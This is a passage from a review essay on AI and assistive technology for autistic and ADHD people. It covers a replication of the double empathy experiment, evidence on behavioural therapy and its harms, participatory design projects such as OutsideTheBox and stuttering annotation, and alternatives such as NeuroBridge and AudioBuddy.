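The original study's weakness was its small number of chains. If the second person in a chain forgets half the story, the next six can pass on only what is left, so scores within a chain are not independent. With only three chains per group, one or two forgetful people could make a whole group look bad, and the original regression did not allow for this.

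*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and accounted for the chains in its analysis. The journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 72 | 311 |
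| Chains | 9, of eight people | 54 planned, of six people |
| Places | One | Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas |
| What people passed on | A story | A story and a factual passage |
| Who knew about their partners' diagnoses | Everyone | About two-thirds |
| Details kept by mixed chains | Fewer than the other chains | About as many as the other chains |
| Rapport | Higher in both kinds of unmixed chain | Highest in non-autistic chains |

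The mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model that left out the type of chain, by a factor of 125 for the factual passage and about 8 for the story. Even the factor of 8 is fairly strong evidence that the type of chain made little difference. Unexpectedly, the autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, but this did not happen with the factual passage.

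The findings on rapport also changed. On a scale from 0 to 500, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 35 points higher than those in either autistic or mixed chains. Rapport was no higher in the autistic chains than in the mixed ones, so the figures don't support the statement in Crompton and colleagues' discussion that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other.

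They suggest that the new sample's greater variety in age, gender and ethnicity may have mattered more than whether partners were both autistic. Younger participants may also have masked more, which could have made the mixed conversations go better, though nobody measured masking. Chance is another plausible explanation, because the original result came from three mixed chains.

The evidence still supports part of Milton's thesis. In both experiments, autistic people passed information to each other well, which is hard to explain if autism is a general failure to communicate. Other research cited by Crompton and colleagues shows that non-autistic people misread autistic people's feelings, quickly form bad impressions of them and are then reluctant to spend time with them. But the specific prediction that information gets lost between the two groups failed its best test so far. Mixed pairs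 may still have trouble in ordinary conversation, because retelling a story is easier than most social interaction. It involves no teasing, hinting or deciding whose turn it is to speak.

For designers, the replication weakens one common reason for training autistic adults, because those in the mixed chains could already get information across to non-autistic partners. It also suggests that telling people whether their partner is autistic may be an easier way to help. Listeners who knew this gave rapport ratings about 20 points higher than those who did not. But this was a small effect in a friendly laboratory, and many autistic people keep their diagnosis private at work because they expect discrimination.

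### Behavioural and social-skills therapy

Behavioural therapy is very common in the United States. *Addressing the autism mental health crisis* (Pantazakos and Vanaken, 2023) cites a study of more than 43,000 children diagnosed as autistic, about 63% of whom were receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA). Schuck and colleagues report that traditional ABA has some benefits for language, social functioning, everyday skills and challenging behaviour, but that there is little experimental evidence on how the children fare as adults.

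How strong those benefits look depends on which studies one counts. In *Project AIM* (2020), Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues combined 150 reports on early interventions for autistic children up to the age of eight. When they included every study, behavioural therapy had positive effects, as did two gentler approaches: developmental therapy, which works through play and responsive adults, and naturalistic developmental behavioural intervention (NDBI), which uses behavioural techniques during play and everyday routines. When they counted only randomised trials, the evidence for traditional behavioural therapy disappeared, but the other two still showed benefits. When they also excluded outcomes that might have been biased because the assessor knew who had been treated, no type of intervention had a significant effect on any outcome. Few studies met that last standard, so the result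 reflects a shortage of good evidence as much as evidence that therapy fails.

The PACT trial in England, one of the better trials, changed the parents' behaviour first. Therapists showed parents videos of themselves playing with their autistic child and helped them notice and respond to the child's attempts to communicate. Pickles, Le Couteur and colleagues (2016) followed up the children about six years later and found that they had milder autism symptoms than children who had received the usual care, but similar levels of anxiety, depression and challenging behaviour. A child's symptom score can therefore move towards the typical range without any sign that the child feels better.

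The evidence of harm is weaker still, partly because researchers have seldom looked for it. In *Adverse event reporting in intervention research for young autistic children* (2021), Bottema-Beutel, Crowley and colleagues re-examined the same 150 reports and found that only 11 mentioned adverse events. Researchers running a drug trial would have to record every child who became distressed or stopped sleeping, but in most therapy trials nobody would know if this happened. Schuck and colleagues add that researchers who study ABA often have financial or professional interests in it and seldom disclose them fully.

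The best-known figure for harm comes from Henny Kupferstein's (2018) online survey of 460 autistic adults and caregivers. Of the respondents who had received ABA, 46% met the survey's threshold for post-traumatic stress. Behaviour analysts objected that the questions were leading and that people with bad experiences were more likely to respond. Both criticisms are fair, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how many people ABA traumatises. But it is consistent with many autistic adults' accounts of therapists who suppressed their stimming or insisted on eye contact, and researchers running the trials did not collect the data that could have contradicted those accounts.

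Schuck and colleagues try to reconcile therapy with neurodiversity. They point out that many neurodiversity advocates accept an intervention if it is respectful, teaches something useful and improves the person's life as that person experiences it. They believe NDBIs come closest to meeting these conditions, because the therapist follows the child's interests and the reward is part of the activity. For example, a girl who asks for a ball gets the ball rather than a sweet.

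Most of the authors have worked as NDBI clinicians, so they know the method well and have a stake in it. They admit that NDBIs need to improve. The main difficulty is that a gentler method can still serve the old goal of neurotypical behaviour. A therapist who holds a favourite toy next to her face until a boy looks at her eyes is kinder than one who grabs his chin, but both have decided that he should make eye contact.

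### How much of this applies to AI

The findings on distress during eye contact, on masking and on harm from therapy all come from interactions between people. Applying them to a robot or an app is an inference that could overstate or understate the harm.

Practising eye contact may be easier to bear with a machine than with a person. Some of the people Trevisan and colleagues studied found it helpful to practise with photographs, and a robot's eyes may feel less intrusive than a stranger's. An adult can also close an app more easily than walk out of a therapy session. But a system that tracks only gaze will keep prompting a child who turns pale, where a therapist could notice and stop. A machine at home can also deliver far more hours of correction than a family could afford from a therapist.

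### Critics, users and families

Autistic critics object to normalisation even when it works. In their view, a child who learns to sit still and make eye contact takes on a lifelong effort for other people's comfort. Trevisan and colleagues quote one forum member who called such training "neurotypical tyranny". The evidence on masking supports these critics' concern but does not prove them right.

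Other autistic people want to learn social skills. Almost everyone the Noora researchers spoke to said they wanted to improve their social communication, and Schuck and colleagues note that many autistic people feel lonely and isolated. Someone who wants a girlfriend or a job cannot wait for society to change. Pantazakos and Vanaken, who support neurodiversity, criticise advocates who would change only the environment. They argue that good therapy sometimes has to challenge a client's beliefs and habits, autistic or not, and that a purely hands-off approach leaves people without help.

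Many parents and clinicians of people with high support needs think both of these groups overlook such people. Some use the term "profound autism" for people who need an adult nearby at all times and usually have little speech, a severe intellectual disability or both. A mother whose 15-year-old son cannot speak, runs into traffic and bites his own arms may find a debate about eye contact at job interviews irrelevant. Frith similarly complains that neurodiversity suits people diagnosed late.

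These families have a point. Van der Putten and colleagues excluded people with an intellectual disability, Hadjikhani and colleagues scanned only people of normal intelligence, and everyone in the experiments by Crompton and colleagues could retell a story aloud. The forum members could all write about their experiences. Researchers therefore know very little about masking in people with the greatest needs, or about how eye contact feels to them.

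The most urgent problems may be different for autistic people who also have an intellectual disability. Pantazakos and Vanaken cite a study of over 2.5 million people in which autistic people were more likely to die early from almost every cause. Those who also had an intellectual disability were at the highest risk, particularly of dying from physical illness, so teaching someone to show where they feel pain could save their life.

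Neurodiversity advocates reply that high support needs make it more important to question the goals of therapy. A child who cannot speak cannot say that a session is painful, and may be able to refuse only through the behaviour the therapy is meant to reduce. One forum member wrote on behalf of autistic three-year-olds "who can't articulate those feelings". A parent could fairly answer that an articulate adult does not know what a particular child feels. But a therapist doesn't know either, and very few trials have recorded signs of distress, which would help settle the question.

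Parents also disagree with one another. Schuck and colleagues report that parents are more likely than autistic people to want a cure for autism, but that many have embraced neurodiversity.

### Skills, injuries and harmless differences

Developers and therapists often combine three aims under headings such as "social skills" or "problem behaviour", and separating them makes much of the dispute easier to follow.

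| Aim | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a skill that someone asks for | A man wants to practise for job interviews | It helps him get what he wanted, at a cost he accepts |
| Preventing injury | A girl bangs her head against a wall | The injuries stop, and someone looks for the cause |
| Removing a harmless difference | A boy flaps his hands when he is happy | He gains something that he could not get if others simply left him alone |

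The case for the first two is strong, and many critics of normalisation accept both. But a good aim does not justify every method. When Schuck and colleagues wrote in 2021, the Judge Rotenberg Center in the United States was still using electric shocks, which its defenders present as a way to stop severe self-injury.

The third aim is the one neurodiversity advocates reject, and it has the least evidence behind it. Its defenders usually argue that the difference is not harmless, because other children will bully a boy who flaps his hands. That risk is real, and it may be worth telling him about it when he is old enough to decide. But the bullies cause the harm, and if a school trains only the boy, they can still bully someone else.

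A two-year-old does not ask to be taught skills, so adults have to judge what the child would want. One useful sign is whether the child keeps using a skill after the praise stops. A girl who learns to tap a picture of a cup will probably keep doing it because it gets her a drink. If she stops making eye contact as soon as a robot stops rewarding it, she probably got nothing from it except the reward.

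Teaching the same behaviour can also serve different aims for different people. The salesperson on the forum found eye contact unpleasant but useful for the job. For a child who listens better while looking away, avoiding eye contact may be a harmless difference that adults are trying to remove.

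## Involving neurodivergent people in setting goals, labels and tests

Whether a behaviour is worth changing depends partly on what the person wants, so many critics propose giving neurodivergent people a say in the design. This is called participatory design, although researchers use the term loosely. *Participatory Methods to Engage Autistic People in the Design of Digital Technology* (Maun, Fabri and Trevorrow, 2023) counted a project as participatory only if autistic people contributed ideas and took part in decisions, rather than just giving feedback on a prototype.

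### Degrees of participation

Suppose a company is developing a wristband that detects stress. An autistic woman who tests the finished product can say that the strap itches. If she joins earlier as an adviser, she can recommend that the alerts go only to her, but the company can ignore her. If she shares in the decisions, she can insist on it. And if the company asks her to choose the problem, she may choose office noise, which a wristband won't reduce.

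AI systems require decisions that simpler devices do not, such as how to label training data. The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical app for a girl with ADHD who listens best while looking out of the window.

| Decision | She has little say | She has a real say |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The developers tell her the app will help her face the teacher | She says she wants to know what the homework is, and they work on that |
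| Collecting data | She lets them film her | She chooses which lessons they film and can delete recordings |
| Writing the labelling rules | Adults decide what "attentive" looks like | She and other pupils with ADHD help write the definition |
| Judging outputs | She says whether she likes the stars | She points out where the app misjudged her, and the developers correct it |
| Deciding on release | She hears that her school has bought the app | She and other pupils can delay the release until the developers fix its faults |

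Professionals often judge what these systems produce. *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (2026) describes an AI system that generates dialogues for autism therapy. Two doctors scored the dialogues from 0 to 4 on 11 dimensions, paying attention to safety, language and the use of ABA principles. Doctors are well placed to spot unsafe advice, but a dialogue could score highly for applying ABA correctly even if an autistic adult would object to what it taught.

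Researchers also tend to choose the problem themselves. Maye and Brodersen Hansen (2025), in *Involvement of autistic adults in the participatory design of technology*, examined 11 projects and found that all but one had a topic set in advance. The exception was ASCmeI.T, an app that let autistic people record short videos about technology they would like. It collected more than 30 videos, but it is unclear how much the contributors influenced what happened to their ideas. Machine learning and AI were the most common technologies in the wider research on autistic adults that Maye and Brodersen Hansen screened, but neither was the main technology in any of the 11 projects.

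Maye and Brodersen Hansen note that some autistic people may prefer a smaller role to having as much say as possible. For example, someone who is happy to test an app for an hour may not want to spend a year in meetings.

### How OutsideTheBox worked

The OutsideTheBox project gave autistic children an unusually large say in design. Over three years from June 2014, researchers at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, designed digital objects with nine children aged six to nine. *Thinking OutsideTheBox* (Frauenberger, Spiel and Makhaeva, 2018) describes each child's project, using invented names for the children.

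The researchers first interviewed the child, parents and teachers. They then met the child about once a fortnight, at school or at the university, for 10 to 20 sessions. Two researchers attended each session. One, the "Play Partner", took the child's side and helped with whatever the child wanted to make. The other, the "Active Observer", set the agenda, brought materials and kept time. The Play Partner also had to follow the Active Observer's instructions, so the child had an adult ally instead of two adults in charge.

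Each design started from something the child already loved, and the researchers introduced new elements gradually. Dean, who was eight, planned a sequel to his favourite film, travelling to the year 3000 on a "magic" silver carpet. But the researchers had already decided that each project would produce a digital object, and that the object should give the child good experiences to share with other people.

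Blaine, a six-year-old who thought of himself as a scientist, sometimes became very upset in class and said he could not remember what had happened. He proposed one machine to help him concentrate and another to help him remember, and the two ideas merged into ThinkM, a pair of headphones with a camera and a pulse sensor. The camera took a picture every ten seconds, and Blaine could later look at the pictures together with his pulse. After a week, ThinkM marked half of the pictures as deleted, and after another week only a quarter remained. Blaine had compared this gradual deletion to how a brain forgets, and it also gave his classmates some privacy.

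ThinkM recorded some of the same data as the distress monitors described earlier, but it did not classify Blaine's emotions or send alerts to his teacher. Blaine experimented to find out how his pulse related to his feelings and interpreted the results himself.

*Effects of Participatory Evaluation* (Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for evaluating the objects in which children help set the goals, gather the data and interpret the results. Six-year-old Oliver used happy and sad smileys to comment on his light table, and the researchers treated a smiley as a statement in its own right. Nine-year-old Mia had helped design an alarm clock with a vibrating cushion because she hated the sound of her old one. The researchers asked her to write newspaper advertisements for it, which showed them what she valued about it. She went on to make small magazines and hand them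 out at school, a benefit that a standard questionnaire would probably have missed.

### What did not work in OutsideTheBox

Some of the objects were of little practical use. Blaine never used ThinkM as planned after the project, though he kept it in his room and proudly told visitors how he had invented it. Oliver's light table ended up in a box in his classroom, and its surface showed few signs of use. Quentin, who was nine, wanted a machine that printed money. Spiel and colleagues admit that they never followed up on this idea, although they had promised to take his interests seriously.

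One of the designs also contained a norm. Claude, who was six, had a wearable screen that showed how loud his surroundings were. Above a certain level it displayed "too loud", which the researchers intended to help him regulate his voice. Claude soon lost interest and gave the device back. Dean's device also set a limit, but he had asked for it himself. It paused after three film trailers so that he would not get stuck on one activity.

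Andy, who was eight, refused to work with the researchers for about the first ten minutes of each meeting. They continued because afterwards he would run to his teacher and say it had been the best session so far. They may well have been right to continue, but adults were still deciding whether to go by his refusal or his later praise.

Frauenberger and colleagues acknowledge two larger limitations. All the children had good language skills and no significant intellectual disability, partly because access to special schools was difficult to arrange. The method is also hard to scale up, since two doctoral students worked full-time on objects for nine children. The team learned a lot about designing with a child but produced no guidelines on what to build for others.

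The researchers had not tried their methods with groups, but a later project in Vienna did, according to *Citizen involvement in research on technological innovations for health, care or well-being*. Over three years, researchers worked with three mixed groups of neurodivergent and neurotypical children at two primary schools to develop technology for playing together.

### What reviews of participatory methods found

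Maun, Fabri and Trevorrow reviewed 18 papers on designing technology with autistic people aged 12 and over. Participants became more involved when they could handle a working prototype, see their own ideas in the design and understand what the researchers expected of them. Quiet, familiar rooms helped, while bright lights and strong smells made it harder to take part. Participants aged 12 or 13 did better with structured activities, whereas college and university students benefited from the freedom to explore.

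This advice is useful for planning workshops, but a teenager might enjoy every session without changing anything important about the product. Maun and colleagues also count better teamwork, as reported by teachers, among the benefits. That may be welcome, but it means the researchers judged participatory design partly by whether it made autistic teenagers better at a typical social skill.

*Using Participatory Design to Develop Communication-Supporting Technology*, a newer review by Ansari, Anvari and colleagues, found only eight suitable studies from 2006 to 2023, including OutsideTheBox. Its most important finding is that most of the tools were still designed to remedy a deficit, often by bringing children's communication closer to neurotypical standards. Involving children had not been enough to change that goal. In one study, experts chose the educational goals in advance, and the children's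 task was to turn them into a game.

Neither review has much evidence on ADHD. Maun and colleagues looked only at autism, and six of the eight studies in the newer review recruited autistic children. Research on participation with children with ADHD does exist. For example, *A framework for remotely enabled co-design with young people* (Morris, Douch and colleagues, 2024) covers remote design with neurodivergent children and their caregivers.

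### Who writes the labelling rules

Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, involved people who stutter in deciding how to label stuttered speech, a decision developers usually make alone. Stuttering is a neurodevelopmental condition that interrupts speech. Speech recognition works badly for many people who stutter, partly because the training data leaves out or mislabels their stuttering.

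The largest English collection of stuttered speech, Sep-28k, contains more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Annotators marked five kinds of event, including blocks, in which the speaker gets stuck, and prolongations, in which a sound is drawn out. They often disagreed, and their agreement score for prolongations was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Two researchers who stutter later relabelled 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them. Across the five kinds of event, they removed 939 labels and added 352. Many of the removed labels had been applied to ordinary speech, such as a long "um" from someone who was thinking. One of the two researchers was Wu, so the comparison shows how differently people hear stuttering but cannot prove which labels are right.

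To write better rules, Tang, Li and Wu held workshops with two AI professionals who stutter and two speech-language pathologists, one of whom also stutters. Four other people who stutter then reviewed the labels on their own recordings.

Charan, one of the AI professionals, paid attention to breathing and noticed blocks that fluent listeners missed, so the team told annotators to listen for breathing sounds before and after sentences. Jia, the pathologist who stutters, objected that people also use breathing to avoid stuttering. Wu asked whether someone who hides a stutter in this way is still stuttering, and Jia called that "the one-million-dollar question". The team kept the tip but added a note that such tips were "not prescriptive" and should encourage annotators to think more deeply.

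The speakers knew things about their own speech that no annotator could hear. Tatianna, one of the four, agreed that a passage in her recording sounded like a repetition, but she knew that she sounded that way when she was blocked.

The study had only eight participants, many with technical or professional expertise. The team still used the five categories from Sep-28k, and did not test whether a speech recogniser trained on the new labels would work better.

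### What would carry over to autism and ADHD

The method would apply to autism and ADHD better than the rules would. Pupils with ADHD could help rewrite a rule that marks anyone who looks away from the teacher as inattentive. Autistic people could help decide which repetitive movements need separate labels, and could ask annotators to choose "unclear" when they cannot tell what a movement means.

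Jia's question applies to masking. If an annotator watches a video of a meeting and labels an autistic man calm when he is masking, only he can correct the label, and he may not want his employer to know he was masking.

Sharing a diagnosis with someone is not always enough to label their data accurately. As mentioned earlier, autistic observers were no better than non-autistic ones at recognising autistic people's facial expressions. Developers should therefore ask people to label the emotions in their own recordings where possible, instead of hiring one autistic annotator to interpret everyone else's.

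Attention would be harder to label than stuttering. Tatianna could listen to a recording and recognise a block, but a boy who watches a video of yesterday's lesson may not remember whether he was listening at a particular moment. Asking him during the lesson would interrupt him.

Annotators will also still disagree. Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote, which removes the minority's view from the data. Wu suggested that a series of people review each other's labels instead, and a participant proposed a notation for two possible labels. A system trained on data labelled in these ways could report uncertainty about whether a child was distressed, which would give a carer a reason to ask.

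### What stands in developers' way

Rizvi and colleagues asked the makers of human-like AI what kept them from making their systems more accessible. The 16 participants were researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who worked on systems such as chatbots and robots. Two of them were neurodivergent. Each participant completed two interviews and two surveys.

Most participants had overlooked neurodivergent users' needs. Twelve also thought their work would not affect how users or other researchers saw human communication. Yet one called text-based communication "overly robotic", although many autistic people prefer it. A developer who sees speech as the human way to communicate may pass that view on to users.

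Six participants named their employer's priorities as an obstacle, more than named any other. Three mentioned technical difficulties, one a lack of funding and one a lack of time. One said accessibility was not one of the company's strengths because it did not sell to consumers. Others considered accessibility or ethics another team's job.

These answers are about accessibility in general, and 16 people cannot represent the industry. But if employers' priorities are the main obstacle, better advice on running workshops will do little until managers provide time and money for them. Personal contact may also help, since one participant had thought about accessibility for people with impaired vision because of a sibling.

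### Problems that participation does not solve

**Token involvement.** A company can consult neurodivergent people and then do what it had already planned. Rizvi and colleagues therefore argue that communities need the power to change a system's design, implementation and outcome. For example, AccessASD, a project that Maye and Brodersen Hansen reviewed, first aimed to reduce social barriers but changed its focus to anxiety after discussions with autistic people.

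Participants' satisfaction is a poor test of whether they had influence, because people who have never had a say before may be grateful for very little. A designer told Rizvi and colleagues that neurodivergent people showed an "outsized appreciation" for being considered at all. Tang, Li and Wu similarly warn that disabled people may lower their expectations because so much of what they use is inaccessible.

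Labelling is slow, skilled work, and Tang, Li and Wu describe fair pay for disabled contributors as an open question in this kind of research. One of the AI professionals who stutter said annotators might need to replay a clip many times to count the repetitions. Listening to one's own stuttering can also be upsetting. If a company pays its engineers but expects autistic people to contribute for free, it will mostly hear from those who can afford to volunteer. Children may have their own idea of fair payment. Quentin preferred his school's science club because he could take home something finished every time.

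**High support needs.** People who can comfortably attend a workshop may have different needs from those who cannot. In one project that Maye and Brodersen Hansen reviewed, researchers designing a game for young autistic children who did not speak worked instead with autistic college students who had struggled with speech when they were younger. The students probably understood the children's situation better than most adults would, but they could not know what a particular child wanted.

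Researchers often ask parents rather than autistic children. *AutiHero* (2025) describes a system that parents use to create stories for their autistic children. Parents rated their children's engagement during a two-week trial, partly because the researchers thought the children's own answers would be hard to collect reliably. For *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026), researchers interviewed five caregivers and acknowledged that the children might see the technology differently. A boy may feel that his mother is spying on him with a bedroom door sensor that she finds reassuring.

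People can take part without speaking. Ansari and colleagues describe a project by Wilson and colleagues with autistic children who spoke very little. Over 40 weeks in a school gym, the researchers watched what the children chose to play with and noticed that they were drawn to balls, so they developed a ball with sensors that the children could use to express themselves. The project shows that researchers can base a design on what a child does freely, though it took much longer than a survey of parents and adults still had to interpret what the children did.

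Neurodivergent people do not all hear or want the same things. Charan heard a brief block in one recording that Wu could not hear even after they replayed it. Two of the people who reviewed their own recordings cared most about self-acceptance in speech therapy, but one of them recognised that others want to become more fluent. In OutsideTheBox, a younger brother felt that the researchers took his needs less seriously than his older brother's.

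Developers can settle some disagreements by letting each user choose the settings, but they cannot settle whether to release a product that way. Participants may also choose a goal that follows neurotypical norms. If a group of autistic adults asked for an app to help them make eye contact in job interviews, a developer who refused would be overruling them in the name of neurodiversity. But their choice would not justify giving the same app to a four-year-old.

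Many researchers value participation for ethical reasons. Maye and Brodersen Hansen regard giving users influence over a design as an obligation, and Ansari and colleagues link children's involvement to their rights under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. These arguments hold even if participation does not produce better technology. There is very little evidence that it does, and trials are lacking.

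Half of the eight studies that Ansari and colleagues reviewed reported no evaluation of their tool, in some cases because it was unfinished. The others tended to use methods the researchers had developed themselves and to test the tool with people who had helped design it. Testing with co-designers makes a favourable result more likely, because a child who has spent a year helping to design a tool may be proud of it even if it is not very useful.

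None of the studies described here compared a participatory design with a conventional one. For a fair comparison, two teams could work on the same problem with the same budget, but only one would include neurodivergent people in its decisions. Other neurodivergent people, who had worked on neither design, would then try both and help decide what counted as success. If the neurodivergent team members also chose the problem, the teams would probably build different things, but researchers could still check which ones people were using after six months.

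## Systems built for goals other than typical behaviour

Some developers have built systems that train neurotypical people rather than neurodivergent people, or that deal with the noise in a room. Others have built systems that support the way a person already communicates, or that let the user decide what the system is for. Most of the systems described here are prototypes that fewer than 20 people have tried.

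### Teaching neurotypical people to adapt

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat program of the same name in which neurotypical people practise talking to an AI character who is direct and literal. The user picks a topic, such as machine learning, and types a message. A language model rewrites the message in three ways, and the user chooses which one to send. For example, someone who wants to speed up a program could send "What methods can be used?", which is clear, or "Is there a way?", which could be read as a yes-or-no question. If the user sends the second, the character asks which meaning they intended, and a feedback panel then explains both readings and suggests a better wording.

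The program has four exercises. Three cover indirect requests ("Can you open the window?"), figures of speech, and emojis with several meanings. In the fourth, the character writes something blunt, and two of the three reply options treat it as rude.

Three autistic students tried the program at three stages of its development. They wanted the character to ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because that was closer to what they do. The team kept the word "autism" out of the model's instructions to avoid stereotypes, and gave the model sample answers to imitate.

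Twelve neurotypical people aged 18 to 34 then used NeuroBridge on a university campus, in a single session of about 90 minutes. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The simulation helped me recognise differences in communication style | 5.83 |
| It will influence how I communicate with autistic people | 5.58 |
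| I prefer it to awareness blogs and videos | 5.92 |
| Autism can be viewed as a social difference that others need to understand | 6.42 |
| Social skills training can benefit autistic people | 5.33 |

Nobody rated these statements before the session, so the figures don't show that anyone's opinion changed. People's behaviour is slightly better evidence. When they did a similar exercise later, most chose the clearest wording and gave reasons based on the earlier feedback. But they were still talking to the same software, whereas the developers of Noora, the chatbot that coaches autistic people, tested its users in conversation with a person.

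Some participants thought less of autistic people afterwards. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Others could not believe that a thumbs-up would confuse anyone, although the autistic advisers had said that simple expressions can be confusing in some contexts. Many autistic people use metaphors easily, so a program with one very literal character can replace one stereotype with another. Participants in Haroon and colleagues' study suggested adding more characters and linking to autistic people's own accounts.

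The exercise on bluntness matters most, because the evidence on the double empathy problem is stronger for bad first impressions than for lost information. But the exercise worked badly. Several participants did not find the character's messages blunt, so they could not see why the program offered them replies such as "What's with the attitude?" All the complaints about feeling attacked or sidelined came from this exercise. One participant said the feedback "takes agency away from me", which is close to what autistic critics say about social skills training.

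Neurotypical people can also learn without AI. Rizvi developed an online course that teaches colleagues of autistic people to communicate inclusively. In one of its videos, an autistic woman becomes overwhelmed after a colleague draws attention to the way she twirls her hair.

### Changing the noise

In *Understanding Noise Sensitivity through Interactions in Two Online Autism Forums*, Dotch, Johnson and colleagues (2023) report that 50% to 70% of autistic people are sensitive to noise. They criticise earlier research for trying to normalise these people's behaviour. In *Accessibility through Awareness of Noise Sensitivity Management and Regulation Practices*, Dotch, Mavrovounioti and colleagues (2024) distinguish managing the sound around a person from helping that person stay calm.

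Emani Hicks, who previously published as Emani Dotch, has an autistic family member who once shouted at her to stop making a noise, according to UC Irvine. *Informing the Design of Mobile and Wearable Technology for Noise Sensitivity* (Hicks, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops in which she and her team asked noise-sensitive people what they would build. The 20 participants were aged 8 to 69 and included some carers.

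Children mostly designed games. A 14-year-old who thought meditation "should be outlawed" invented a farming game in which she could take out her anger by wrecking things. Adults preferred guidance. A 27-year-old man and his mother designed an app that shows one step at a time, because he cannot cope with a list of options when he panics.

Most of the designs helped an individual cope, even though the researchers had specifically asked about social causes and solutions. Hicks and colleagues think people wanted immediate relief. The workshop materials may also have influenced the designs, since participants received outlines of phones, tablets and watches, and the later workshops asked for an app to control "your feelings". Participants given a floor plan might have redesigned a shared space, such as the school canteen.

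The team then built AudioBuddy, an app for the iPhone and Apple Watch. It warns the wearer when the noise level or their heart rate passes a threshold set for them, and it suggests ways to calm down. The wearer can also alert a companion. Hicks, Rieffel and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration and Assistive Technology*, tested the app for two weeks with 11 noise-sensitive people and seven companions, mostly parents.

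Some people noticed new patterns, such as a heart rate that jumped in a shop that was not especially loud. Companions changed too, and one mother said she now had "a little bit more grace" for her daughter. This is useful because it shows that data from a device on one person's wrist can lead another person to adapt.

The alerts to companions worked less well, and people hardly used them. Someone who is already overwhelmed cannot easily find the right button. Sending the alert automatically would solve that problem but make privacy worse. One father already worried that seeing his child's data was like spying. The researchers suggest letting people choose what they share, and sending companions a delayed summary instead of live readings.

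The watch also measures only loudness, but many people react to quiet sounds such as chewing or a panting dog. A low reading could count against them if a manager took it as proof that the office was quiet enough. In *More than noise*, interviews with autistic people suggest that other people's ideas of what is normal make noise sensitivity much harder to live with.

Machine learning could help people who find particular sounds distressing by recognising those sounds. *Sona* (Huang, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reduces the sounds a user finds distressing and lets others through. A woman who cannot bear the sound of chewing could stay at the dinner table and still hear the conversation, whereas ordinary noise-cancelling headphones would block out both. *Low-latency Assistive Audio Enhancement for Neurodivergent People* (2025) proposes a similar filter and warns that relying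 too heavily on noise cancellation may make it harder for people to develop ways to cope.

These filters change what one person hears but don't make the room quieter. Hicks and colleagues' workshop paper describes Tunee, a speaker that lets housemates share their noise preferences. In a study outside disability research, its users thought more about the noise they made and changed their behaviour to suit each other. Two related ideas are still proposals. The AudioBuddy team has suggested a display for classrooms and workplaces that would show the general noise level without singling anyone out. *Remote Triggers* (2026) calls for individual control over sound on social platforms, where a video that relaxes one person can distress another.

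### Supporting a person's own way of communicating

Mel Baggs, an autistic writer who did not speak, made a video called "In My Language". According to *I Am Human, Just Like You* (Le, 2024), Baggs objected that people judge someone's intelligence, and even whether they are a person, by whether they express themselves in a form that neurotypical society recognises. Tang and colleagues ask AI researchers to take gaze, gesture and movement seriously as communication, and note that repetitive movements can also be a way of communicating.

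A stimming detector could be redesigned to help carers understand what a person's stims mean. Suppose a girl who does not speak hums in one way when she is happy and in another when she wants to leave. Her family could label recordings of both, and a tablet could tell a new carer what each hum usually means. The carer would have to learn her language, instead of her first having to learn to tap pictures. Her family could still be wrong about a hum, so she would need some way to reject the system's interpretation, such as pushing the tablet away.

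That system is hypothetical, and Tang and colleagues' worked examples concern deafness, blindness and stuttering. The closest real cases are the sensor ball and the app that led a teacher to look for meaning in a child's noises, both mentioned earlier.

Haroon and Dogar built a messaging app in which autistic users can ask a language model about a conversation as it happens. According to Haroon and colleagues, users found it convenient for getting clarification and better than tone indicators, the short tags some people add to show that they are joking or serious. Haroon and colleagues say most aids of this kind still promote adaptation to the dominant norm. That criticism is fairer of software that softens a message than of software that explains one.

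### Letting the user set the goal

van Huizen and colleagues describe MyDayLight, a set of one or more lights that serve as cues for action. The designers supplied the lights and left out the schedule. No two participants used them in the same way. A light could be a reminder to do the laundry or a reminder to rest, and the person could attach it to a routine they already had.

Van Huizen and colleagues went further in 11 case studies in the Netherlands, in which autistic people aged 14 to 39 designed their own aids over two to eight months. The participants first photographed the aids they already used. At the end, they tried out a prototype and marked what they were satisfied or dissatisfied with. Nearly all worked with a parent, partner, carer or researcher of their choice.

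The case studies show that people can take charge of such a project, but they do not measure how much the finished aids helped. A carer who helps choose the goal may also steer the choice. All the participants had an IQ above 70, so the findings do not extend to people with an intellectual disability.

A light needs no AI and is simple enough for anyone to control by moving it to another room or unplugging it. An AI reminder that learned from its user's habits might need less setting up, but the user would also need to be able to see what it had learned, correct it and switch the learning off.

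### What three theories ask of developers

Le reports that Williams, Boyd and Gilbert use the word **"counterventions"** for "interventions for interventionists". They locate the problem in social norms rather than in the disabled person. If a therapist requested an eye-contact robot, a developer who followed them would ask why the therapist wanted one. The result might be training that helps therapists notice when a child is listening without looking.

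Le also mentions that Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues planned a social robot to treat "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder", but abandoned the plan because it might harm neurotypical people. Readers who take this as satire may ask why the same worry has not stopped more robots for autistic people.

However, social norms do not explain every difficulty neurodivergent people face. Fireworks can hurt a noise-sensitive man's ears no matter how accepting his friends are. Le, who writes from personal experience of autism and ADHD, does not condemn medical approaches and calls it a privilege to be able to theorise without facing the harsher side of disability.

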